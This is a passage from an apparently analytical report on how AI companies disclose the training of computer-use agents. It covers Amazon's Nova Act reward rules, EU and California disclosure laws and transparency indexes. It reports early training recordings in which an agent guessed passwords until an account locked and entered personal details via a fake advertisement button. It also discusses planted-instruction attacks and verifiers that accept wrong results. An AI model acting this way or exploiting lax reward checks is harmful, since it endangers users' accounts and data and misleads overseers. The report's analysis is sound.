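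Google again gave more detail about its benchmark method. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the OSWorld-Verified score is an average over five runs, with at most 100 steps per task. For competitors' models, Google used the scores their developers reported. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.0%, but differences that small mean little when each company uses its own harness.

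Results on specialist software were much lower. In *Evaluating Gemini 3.5 Flash on Computer-Use with Cua-Bench*, Bonacci and DuPont (2026) used early access from Google to test the model on 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards. Gemini fully solved five tasks and partly solved three, for an average score of 0.267. GPT-5.5 came second with 0.24, fully solving six but earning no partial credit. Bonacci and DuPont call the average "mean reward", but it is a test score and not evidence of what Google rewarded in training.

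### Cards that refer to older cards

The Gemini 3.5 Flash model card refers readers to the December 2025 Gemini 3 Flash card for information about training data. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 13 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on OSWorld-Verified, but the December card can't describe any training Google added later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also refers to an earlier card for its training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) lists the model's OSWorld-Verified score of 74.0%, up from 54.3% for the previous Flash-Lite model, in one row of a general results table.

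Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists the Gemini 3.5 Flash card as last updated on 19 May, five weeks before the computer-use launch, so Google didn't revise the card to cover the new tool or the adversarial training. The developer guide has since switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash and labels the 2.5 model "Legacy".

Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026, and the index lists a card with the same date. Press coverage of Argon was mostly about abilities other than computer use. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* gives scores for coding and professional work but none for computer use. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google evaluated the model for risks including prompt injection.

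Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the same safety measures, including model training, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. By November Google had replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks (Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*). On 23 November the index had no card for Carbon, Neon or the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The cards may just be late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before its card was ready (Fortune, 2025).

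### Whether a general model is harder to document

Building computer use into a general model makes it harder to measure the effect of the screen training. If Google trains one model on code, images and screens together, better results on the hotel form could come from better vision or planning rather than from screen practice. To isolate the effect of screen practice, Google would have to train a second version without it, which is expensive for a large model. With a dedicated model, a developer can compare scores before and after the extra training, as CUA-Gym did.

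Describing computer-use training is no harder for a general model than for a specialized one. Practice on a booking site requires a site, a set of tasks and some way to judge the attempts, whether or not the same training run also includes mathematics. A developer that used such practice could list these in a general model's card.

Google has done something similar with Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for robots based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to its card, the training added datasets for "various embodied reasoning tasks" (Google DeepMind, 2026), which is brief but identifies a kind of data. The Gemini 2.5 technical report also has separate passages on code, audio and video, so a report on a general model can discuss its abilities individually.

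Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a separate model with its own model card, but Google describes its screen training there in only one phrase.

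## Amazon's Nova Act

Amazon has published more than Anthropic or Google about training computer-use agents with reinforcement learning, including what an agent must do to earn a reward. Most of this detail comes from the research laboratory behind Nova Act, Amazon's browser agent, and describes the laboratory's general methods. Amazon's documents on Nova Act itself contain much less detail.

### From a plan to a product claim

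Amazon released Nova Act as a research preview in early 2025, calling it "an early checkpoint from a much larger training curriculum". Amazon also wrote that agents "need to be trained via reinforcement learning" in many environments, not only by supervised fine-tuning. This was a view about agents in general and a plan for later models. Amazon didn't say how it had trained the preview model, which could have learned from demonstrations alone.

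Amazon's wording changed in July 2025, when it opened a limited preview for business customers. The AWS post *Amazon Nova Act SDK (preview)*, which AWS News (2025) lists under 28 July, says the model was trained with "reinforcement learning and extensive in-domain browser interaction data". But the Amazon laboratory's post on the same preview, *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, lists massive-scale reinforcement learning among the research problems the laboratory still wanted to solve. Both can be true if Amazon had used some reinforcement learning by then and wanted to use far more.

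Nova Act became generally available in December 2025. According to Amazon AGI Lab's *Building AI agents that actually work*, it runs on a custom version of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model, which the lab trains by reinforcement learning in simulated travel sites, customer databases and project-management tools. Amazon has now disclosed the base model, training method and kind of environment for one product. Each of the other three companies leaves at least one of these out of its official documents.

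AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a Service Card (roughly equivalent to a system card) covering the service as of 2 December 2025, describes the same release with a different emphasis. Its design section describes supervised fine-tuning and data from specialised human annotators, which on its own would suggest that Nova Act learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning appears in a single sentence, in a passage on reliability, as a way to encourage the model to explore and to recover from unexpected events. Neither document on the Nova Act release gives the share of each method. OpenAI described similar roles for the two methods in Operator.

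In the release post, the lab also says it trains the model, the developer kit, the orchestrator and the browser controllers "as a single unified system". A browser controller is ordinary software with no weights to train, so the lab most likely means that it trains the model inside the same harness that customers later use. That could prevent mismatches between training and use, such as a different screenshot size.

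Press reports of the 2025 preview differed in how they described Amazon's plan to emphasise reinforcement learning. TechRadar's *Amazon launches AI agent which can take control of a web browser* left it out and wrongly described Nova Act as a bundle of five existing Nova models, including an image generator and a video generator. The Decoder reported the plan correctly, but added that OpenAI's agent "also used" the method, which could easily lead a reader to think Amazon had already done so. Data Phoenix stayed closest to the original, presenting reinforcement learning as Amazon's view of what agents need. By 2026, the December claim was appearing in general accounts of the product. A profile of the lab by the conference organiser AI Engineer repeats it as fact, without attributing it to Amazon.

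### The laboratory's recipe

The fullest description of the method is Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*. It never mentions Nova Act. Here it stands beside the product documents, item by item:

| Item | Nova Act, in the release post and Service Card | The laboratory's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Custom Nova 2 Lite | An unnamed model with strong general reasoning |
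| Demonstrations and their source | Specialised human annotators; no number | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data and web tasks; source not stated |
| Training environments | Simulated business tools and travel sites | Simulated websites with five required properties |
| Source of tasks | Not stated | Advice on design; no authors named |
| Reward and verifier | Not stated | A check at the end, with partial credit where possible; no formula |
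| Algorithm | "Reinforcement learning" | Several stabilising techniques; no named algorithm |
| Scale | Not stated | Attempts of up to hundreds of steps; no totals |
| Safety training | Data on harmful requests and planted instructions; method not stated | Not covered |
| Overlap with tests | Not stated | Not stated |

The lab trains its agent on simulated sites, which it calls gyms, because a half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or spend $5,000. Live sites also change without warning, so the agent may learn steps that no longer work. A good gym has to resemble real sites, hold plenty of varied data, run without crashing and score attempts correctly. Buttons off the correct route also have to work, so that the agent can learn what happens after a wrong click.

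The lab considers "Buy a shirt" a poor task because almost any purchase satisfies it. A task with constraints, such as buying the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M, forces the agent to filter, compare prices across several pages and check the details. The recipe doesn't identify who writes such tasks, but Amazon advertised for an engineer to help develop environments and tasks in the lab's "gym pod", so staff presumably wrote some of them.

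Amazon's figures for the number of gyms are hard to reconcile. Amazon Science's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, from January 2026, mentions dozens of application domains and thousands of tasks. Later that year, a company article on AI agents quoted Gaurav Mishra, a researcher at the lab, as saying that agents practise in "thousands of realistic simulated environments". The lab may have built many more gyms in between, or Mishra may have counted each task as an environment. The two ways of counting can give very different totals, because one environment can hold hundreds of tasks, as in CUA-Gym. The number of gyms may matter less than their quality. PodRocket's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster*, an interview with the engineer who led the gym-building, makes the case for detailed simulations over thousands of basic ones.

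The lab built a sampler that tracks how often the agent succeeds at each task and favours tasks of middling difficulty, for example those with a success rate of about 30–70%. The reason is clearest in methods that compare attempts at the same task, such as CUA-Gym's, which uses groups of 16. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in about 85% of groups, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. At a success rate of 30%, all 16 fail in only 0.3% of groups.

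Long attempts cause another problem. One program usually generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and small numerical differences between them mean that they assign slightly different probabilities to the same action. If the second program makes every action 1% more likely than the first did, an attempt of 100 actions looks 2.7 times as likely, and one of 300 actions almost 20 times. The lab recommends aligning the two programs' arithmetic and weighting each attempt $\tau$ by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a limit $C$:

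$$w(\tau) = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{generate}}(\tau)},\ C\right)$$

The ratio corrects the mismatch. The limit stops a few extreme attempts from dominating an update, but it adds some bias. The lab doesn't disclose the limit it uses. It also advises against giving long failed attempts more weight just because they contain more text, since the agent may have done most of the early steps correctly.

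In one experiment in the recipe, the researchers gave a model extra training on mathematics and coding, with no web tasks, and it improved on the lab's internal web tests. A rise in any company's browser scores can therefore come from training that didn't involve a browser. In one example, the model without the extra training kept scrolling and gave up, while the model with it worked out that a list of reviews might be under "Marketing" and then "User Content". The lab reports only relative gains, so it is unclear how many more tasks the model completed. To keep the benefit, the lab mixes reasoning data into both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also suggests adding written criticism when a score alone gives too little information for the model to learn why it failed.

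Infrastructure affects the reward too. When a gym crashes, the developer has to decide whether to retry the attempt, discard it or count it as a failure. If it counts as a failure, the agent loses reward for something it didn't cause. In many large systems, generating attempts also takes most of the training time, and a few very long attempts can leave the other machines idle.

### What earns a reward

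Amazon describes the reward most clearly in Amazon Science's January article. Each task's specification lists the required end state, the changes the agent may make to the site's records, and the changes it must never make. For the task "send an e-mail", the database must contain exactly one new e-mail record, and the agent must not have created, changed or deleted anything unrelated.

Amazon gives no formula, but one can write the rule with three sets. Let $\Delta$ be all the changes that an attempt makes to the records, $Q$ the required changes and $P$ the permitted ones, which include $Q$. Then

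$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q \subseteq \Delta \subseteq P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the hotel site, $Q$ would contain the new arrival date, and $P$ might add the time of the edit. This rule gives 0 to a booking with an unwanted room upgrade, which would pass a check of the date alone. However, the rule is only as good as its list of permitted changes. If the list allows any edit to the booking, the upgrade passes. The rule also misses harmful actions that leave no trace in the site's records, such as typing a card number into another company's page.

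Under the rule in the article, an agent earns nothing unless it gets everything right, but the recipe recommends partial credit for milestones "where possible". In the conference talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026) also describes penalties for dangerous steps along the way.

Mishra showed why with recordings from training. An agent has to submit an expense, but its session has expired. Early in training, it guesses passwords until the site blocks the account. In another recording, it clicks a fake "Submit" button in an advertisement and starts entering personal details on a different website. In a recording from later in training, the agent recognises the advertisement, clicks the right button and hands control to the user at the sign-in page. A second AI agent, playing the user, signs in, and the first agent is then ready to submit the expense.

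The simulated user may matter more than the penalty. If a guessed password works with probability $q$ and guessing carries a penalty $k$, guessing earns $q - k$ on average. Without a user to take over, handing control back earns 0, so training favours guessing whenever $q > k$. But if a simulated user signs in and the agent then finishes the task, handing over earns close to 1, and guessing can hardly earn more even without a penalty. Mishra's recording shows that the lab used a simulated user, at least for this task.

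Mishra also said that the lab passes infrastructure errors to the agent and expects it to refresh, wait or ask for help, whereas a conventional system would restart the attempt. He said the lab also studies failures reported by partner companies and internal customers and adds them to training. These failures are at least one source of tasks that the recipe doesn't mention.

Amazon has not published a complete reward program or the size of the penalties and partial credits. It also hasn't said who or what decides that a step is dangerous, or how often its verifiers are wrong. Mishra listed database lookups and AI judges among the possible verifiers, but did so in a general introduction to reinforcement learning. So it's unclear how much of the reward for Amazon's agents comes from AI judges, which can mistake a filled-in form for a saved one.

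It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the model customers use. The lab that wrote the recipe also built Nova Act and says that Nova Act's model trains in its gyms, so the rule about permitted changes probably shaped the product at least in part. The recipe is weaker evidence, because it describes the gyms and the difficulty sampler as things the lab has built, but partial credit and several of the stabilising techniques as methods that help in practice. Mishra's recordings come from the lab's browser training runs, which may have been for a later model than the one released in December.

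### What outsiders can learn from Nova Act Gym

Amazon has released some demonstration sites under the name Nova Act Gym, which it describes in the release post as a "sanitized set of demo environments akin to our RL gyms". AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* uses one of the sites, a fictional exoplanet travel site, to show customers how to test a workflow before using it on real software.

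The sites' code is public. SrcLog's *nova-act-gyms* lists it as a TypeScript project under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and reuse it. Outsiders can see roughly what Amazon considers a realistic practice site, including how its calendars behave and how much data it holds. Researchers could also run other companies' agents on the same pages, or change a menu and see whether Nova Act still completes its tasks.

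None of this shows what Nova Act practised on. Amazon doesn't explain what it removed to sanitise the sites. It may have taken out imitations of real brands, or the training tasks and the programs that scored them. The project's description refers to a "subset of demo environments" that show how Nova Act interacts with web pages, and mentions neither tasks nor rewards. Even if the code contains a scoring program, Amazon may not have used that program in training.

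### Several meanings of 90%

Amazon has used the figure of 90% since the first preview, but for different things.

| Date | Amazon's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Over 90% | Internal tests of date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups |
| July 2025 | 90% or more, "end-to-end" | Early business customers' workflows |
| December 2025 | 90% in the lab's post, over 90% in AWS's | Customers' workflows, such as updating a customer record |
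| 2026 | Over 90% | The reliability that practice in gyms is meant to make possible |

The first figure concerns interactions with single elements of a page. The Decoder accurately reported it as an internal result, but also repeated Amazon's suggestion that Nova Act led on two public tests of locating and using items on a screen. In Amazon's own table, however, Nova Act scored 80.5% on one of those tests, GroundUI Web, behind OpenAI's agent at 82.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 82.5%.

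Success at whole workflows is a much stronger claim than success at individual steps. If each step works 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a ten-step workflow succeeds only 35% of the time. Amazon's July post mentions a benefits registration in which one instruction led to 93 correct steps. To complete workflows of that length 90% of the time without recovering from any mistakes, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. An agent that can recover from mistakes doesn't need to be as accurate at each step, which is one reason Amazon trains for recovery.

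Amazon doesn't say how many workflows or runs the later figures cover, or who judged the runs. Customers seem to have chosen the workflows, which alone could raise the average. If customers tried 20 workflows, of which 8 succeeded 95% of the time and 12 succeeded half the time, the average would be 68%. If they then abandoned the 12 weaker ones, the average for the remaining 8 would be 95%, even though the agent had not improved.

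Retries could have a similar effect. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time reaches 91% if the software detects each failure and tries once more, provided the two attempts are independent. Customers can also split a task into small commands and use ordinary code for awkward steps, such as entering a password. At Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet service, Nova Act works through each software test once, and later runs replay the recorded steps without the model. Amazon hasn't said whether it counted such replays in the 90% figure. If it did, the figure would partly measure how reliably recorded steps can be replayed.

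The Service Card doesn't repeat the figure. AWS tells customers to measure reliability on their own workflows. It defines success as finishing the task as instructed, without errors that need manual intervention, and in line with standards of safety, fairness and reliability. It doesn't say whether a task counts as successful when the agent hands part of it to a person. AWS says its evaluation scores are averages, typically over five runs. Five runs are very few for a single workflow, since an agent with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five about 5% of the time.

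Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it may be too low for some of the uses Amazon advertises. The release post quotes a customer, Sola Systems, that runs critical processes "where errors aren't acceptable" hundreds of thousands of times a month. At 90%, 10,000 of every 100,000 runs would fail. Amazon Science's January article says an agent needs "near-perfect reliability" before it can be trusted with real workflows.

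The 90% figure is also poor evidence for the training method. AWS credits its high completion rates to training the model inside the full system, but it gives no result for a version trained without reinforcement learning. Amazon reported about the same percentage in July and in December, so readers can't tell from the figure whether further training or the new base model helped. The December post also claims leading results on the benchmarks WorkArena L1 and REAL Bench and links to supporting data, but it supports the 90% figure only with an example and customer testimonials.

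### The closure of the San Francisco laboratory

In July 2026 Amazon closed the lab's San Francisco site during wider layoffs. A company spokesperson confirmed the closure to GeekWire and said research on frontier models would continue under Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who joined Amazon in 2024. Amazon did not confirm the claim in The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* that the closure meant it was quitting the race to build the most capable models, and it has since released a large new model. Nova Act remained on sale.

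The lab had about 80 people at its peak. Many of its first members came from Adept, the start-up whose recording method is now in an Anthropic patent. Its founding head, David Luan, left in February 2026. The recipe, the release post and Mishra's talk all came from this group, so Amazon has lost the team that published most of what is known about Nova Act's training.

In 2025 the lab had promised to share more of its research and results on reinforcement learning. It has shared more about the research than the results, since the recipe explains methods but gives no scores that an outsider could check. The abstract for "Boosting RL Solvability", a session at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, is an advertisement for Nova products (Chakraborty, *Amazon Expo*).

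Amazon still publishes research on other models. On 1 December 2026, its Frontier Model Research group, apparently the one Abbeel leads, released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and agent work (Amazon (2026)). Ergo is text-only, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, so it can't read screenshots and doesn't replace Nova Act's model.

The most likely source of new information about Nova Act's training is now AWS, which says it updates its Service Cards as a service develops. The December 2025 card contains one sentence about reinforcement learning.

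## Disclosure laws and transparency scores

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document how they train their models and what they train them to optimise, which could include the reward function of a computer-use agent. But developers give this documentation only to regulators, on request. The public gets a separate summary of the training data, which has no field for rewards. Two California laws also require developers to publish documents about their models, but neither requires them to describe the reward.

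### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text of the law as amended up to July 2026, sets out developers' duties to three audiences. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which can do a wide range of tasks.

| Audience | What the developer owes them | When |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and national authorities | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | On request |
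| Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Information on its abilities, limits and integration | Without a request |
| The public | A summary of the training content | By the time the model goes on the EU market |

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. In the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union, these include "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This seems to require a developer who used reinforcement learning to describe the reward. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced ones, the developer must also describe alignment and fine-tuning in detail where applicable. That would cover, for example, training an agent to ask before it pays for a hotel room.

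It is less clear how much detail the developer has to give. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends about 400 words for the entire training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for. Its sample answer has only one sentence on post-training, which mentions a dataset of human preferences. At that level of detail, a developer could write "reinforcement learning on computer tasks with automatically checked results". The AI Office would learn what kind of reward the developer used, but not that the check on the hotel task overlooks a paid room upgrade.

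The form has room for another 200 words on the reasons for design choices and 300 on how the developer obtained its data, including any work by human annotators. Recorded demonstrations would belong in the data section. The form has no separate field for practice environments or reward functions. The AI Office can go beyond the form, because Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess compliance, and Article 92 lets it run its own evaluation of a model.

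Companies that build on a model are entitled to much less information. Annex XII, which lists what they must receive, includes the type and origin of the training data but leaves out training methods and what the model optimises for. A travel company that built a booking agent on Astra would have no right under Annex XII to know whether OpenAI had rewarded the model for pausing before a payment.

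### What the public summary covers

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover data from every stage of training, including post-training. The table shows where parts of a hotel-booking agent's training would probably appear.

| Part of the training | Place in the public summary |
|---|---|
| Recordings of paid workers changing bookings | A general description, under third-party datasets or "other sources" |
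| Another model's successful attempts | Synthetic data, with the other model's name if it is on the market |
| Scores from a model that judges screenshots | Synthetic data, which includes "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" |
| Marks from human raters | "Other sources", which include data that people generate through reinforcement learning |
| The practice booking site | No field |
| The program that checks the booking database | No field |

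The template may not cover the agent's own attempts either. Its section on synthetic data covers training on the outputs of "another AI model", whereas an agent in reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs. The roughly two million attempts in a full CUA-Gym run might therefore fall outside that section. A company could train an agent mostly by reinforcement learning, with programs as verifiers, and fill in the template correctly without revealing this. It would have to name a rival's model, however, if it had trained the agent by distilling that model.

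The Commission left out such details on purpose. It says it designed the template to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The summary's main purpose is to help people, such as authors whose books a company used, enforce their rights. The Commission also expects it to help researchers, but mainly those who study the data.

The template could reveal more about a dedicated computer-use model than about a general one. When a developer trains a new version of a model that is already on the EU market, the new version's summary only has to cover the added data. Google built Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a summary limited to the added data would show what went into that step, which the model card describes in a single phrase. Google does not seem to have published one. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI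 Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists no summary for this model or for the custom model behind Nova Act.

### What the four companies have published

The duty to publish summaries of training content took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in a January 2026 search, none from a major provider. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for giving only very brief descriptions of training data in their model cards.

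The threat of enforcement seems to have encouraged companies to publish summaries. The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, and the first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days earlier. The tracker now lists 80 summaries, including some from each of the four companies. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the Lab couldn't find one. These include Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, all of which have published OSWorld scores.

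OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed template that doesn't mention reinforcement learning, training environments or computer use. The most relevant passage is under "other sources": "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve". OpenAI gives the example of experienced professionals who created data representing real knowledge work. They may have recorded themselves using office software, written tasks for the model to practise, or written example answers without any software involved.

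OpenAI also says that it may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. These interactions could include sessions in which an agent operated a browser, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of Astra's synthetic training data. At least some of these earlier models could use a computer, so Astra could have learned computer use from them through distillation. OpenAI describes the purposes of the synthetic data only in broad terms, such as reasoning, coding and safety.

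OpenAI's description of its training images is vague. It lists natural scenes, objects, people and diagrams, and elsewhere mentions "text-bearing images", which could include screenshots. Although the list doesn't name screenshots, Astra was almost certainly trained on many of them, given how accurately it locates items on a screen.

Later versions may not bring new information. OpenAI says its disclosures for Astra also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission expects developers to update a summary when further training makes it out of date, but OpenAI could add a large amount of computer-use training without changing any of the broad categories in its summary.

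The other companies' summaries include Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), Amazon last updated its summary for that model on 27 July. The Lab grades summaries from A+ to F on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

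| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |

The small French developer Pleias received an A+ for both, so better grades are possible, although a small company may have far fewer data sources to describe. The grades measure how well a developer completed a template that has no field for rewards, so a company could earn an A+ without disclosing anything about how it scored an agent's attempts.

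The Commission can demand corrections to a summary and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries. The list of websites is one likely problem. The template requires large companies to name the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, by amount of content, but the Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider had named specific sites. A full list might show that a developer had copied pages from a booking site used in a benchmark, but not whether an agent had practised there.

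### California's two laws

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data, including data used for fine-tuning. Developers have to summarise their datasets, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. A collection of recorded hotel bookings would count as a dataset, but a practice site and the program that checks its database probably wouldn't.

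AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers its generative AI services as a group. In it, AWS writes that it "may train and test on licensed and proprietary datasets", as well as synthetic, open-source and public data. The word "may" leaves open whether AWS used any of these sources for Nova Act.

The other law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. When they release a new model of this size, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets.

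SB 53 lets developers publish the disclosures it requires in a system card, and none of them concerns training methods or rewards. A card like Operator's, which has detailed safety tests and two paragraphs on training, could therefore meet the requirements without those paragraphs.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI developers on transparency since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index awards one point for each of 100 items of information a company discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all ranked in the middle. The two averages aren't fully comparable because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies, but companies may also have become more secretive.

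A developer can earn a point in the index while disclosing little about post-training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic full marks for disclosing how it acquires data, based on a passage from the Claude 4 system card. The passage lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic used demonstrations of computer tasks or whether people supplied the reward.

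Other indicators are stricter. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon no point for licensed data because the indicator requires the five largest sources, and Amazon mentions only its agreement with the New York Times. Amazon could earn the point by naming four more publishers, but readers would learn nothing from that about Nova Act's training. A company's total score is therefore a poor guide to how much it has disclosed about its computer-use agent. Amazon has published more than Anthropic about rewards for such agents, but neither of these two indicators reflects that.

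### The case for secrecy and the replies

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for withholding the training method and other details.

The competition argument against disclosure is strongest for practice sites, tasks and reward programs, which are expensive to build but easy to copy. Anyone who obtained Amazon's gyms and their scoring programs could train a rival agent on them the same week.

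The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a general description of the reward. CUA-Gym and other open projects have published complete recipes, so a rival would learn little from reading that a company used database checks for some tasks and a model judge for others. Companies also disclose this kind of detail when it suits them. Amazon has described its rule about required and permitted changes, and OpenAI's staff discussed the reward for ChatGPT agent in a podcast. It is hard to see why the same information would be too sensitive for a system card.

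Companies may also stay silent because they worry about lawsuits. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and a developer that trained on close imitations of commercial websites might not want to list them. That worry is understandable, but it's a poor reason for the law to allow silence, since the EU requires public summaries partly to help people enforce such claims.

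The safety argument also depends on how detailed the disclosure is. If Google published the planted instructions it used in adversarial training, attackers could look for ones it had missed. If a company published its reward programs, a later model might read them in its training data and learn what they don't check. Publishing a verifier's error rate, or stating that an agent earned a reward for asking before a purchase, carries neither risk. OpenAI has disclosed that its graders don't receive the model's chain of thought, and it apparently didn't consider that disclosure a safety problem.

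For some purposes, a company would only need to inform a regulator or an auditor in confidence. Either could confirm that the company used reinforcement learning on computer tasks, or check whether it penalized agents for stopping to ask. Competitors would learn nothing, because the AI Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets. But the regulator or auditor would need more than 400 words on the training process. To find a reward check that overlooks room upgrades, for example, an inspector would need the reward program and a sample of the attempts it had scored.

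To compare two companies' methods or test whether a result holds up, researchers need the details to be published, not just shown to a regulator. Publication also lets many more people look for mistakes. For example, anyone can discover that CUA-Gym's spreadsheet check accepts a formula with six zeros, which a regulator with thousands of such checks to inspect could easily miss.

A developer could share training information with businesses that build on its models if they sign a confidentiality agreement. The European Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act as technology develops, so it could add rewards and practice environments to the information that developers owe these businesses, without waiting for a new act.

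## How to weigh a claim that a product was trained with reinforcement learning

No law requires developers to publish their reward functions, so customers and researchers often have only a phrase such as "trained with reinforcement learning" to interpret. The phrase can mean several things, and it can be true of a computer-use agent even if reinforcement learning had little to do with how the agent learned to use a computer.

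### Six claims behind one phrase

Specialists don't all use the term "reinforcement learning" the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, separates preference tuning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In preference tuning, people choose between pairs of a model's answers, and often a second model learns to predict their choices and then judges answers in their place. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) counts both as reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term for training in which the model keeps producing new attempts, but notes that it can also cover learning without interaction with an environment.

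Even the term "verifiable rewards" doesn't guarantee that a program did the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, and it counts language models that judge answers as verifiers. A customer who reads the term in a product document therefore can't assume that the developer checked a database.

| What the phrase may mean | What would confirm it |
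|---|---|
| The base model had some reinforcement learning, perhaps only on mathematics | The base model's own documentation |
| People rated or compared its answers | A statement of who rated what: the closing message or a recording of the whole attempt |
| The agent practised on computer-use tasks | A description of the websites or desktops it operated during training |
| It earned rewards for completing those tasks | A description of what scored, and a statement that the scores changed the weights |
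| The developer trained the version on sale this way, not just a research version | A document in the past tense that names the version |
| The agent learned from another model that had reinforcement learning | The other model's name, and an account of how its developer trained it |

The phrase "trained with reinforcement learning" would be true of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use even if Google had taught it to use screens entirely from recordings, because Google used reinforcement learning to train its base model.

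A model can benefit from reinforcement learning indirectly, through distillation from another model that was trained with it. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) describes a phone agent that improved by training on reasoning written by another model, Kimi K3.

There is also a real grey area between imitation and reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training moves the weights in the direction

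$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make attempt $\tau$ more likely. If this gradient is multiplied by a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, failures contribute nothing, and the update has the same direction as fine-tuning on the model's own successes. A developer who repeats this with fresh attempts from the newest model could accurately call it either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The equivalence doesn't hold for Fara-7B, because other models made the attempts it learned from. So it helps to ask whose attempts a developer trained on, and whether it kept replacing them as the model improved.

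### Ranking the sources

The order below is for one question: did the developer train this product with reinforcement learning on computer-use tasks?

| Rank | Source | Example | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical paper with code | CUA-Gym's reward programs | Outsiders can read the code and find mistakes |
| 2 | System card | OpenAI's card for Operator | Names the product and describes what OpenAI did |
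| 3 | Company research post | Amazon's recipe for training agents | Detailed, but never mentions Nova Act |
| 4 | Staff interview | The podcast on ChatGPT agent | First-hand, but from memory |
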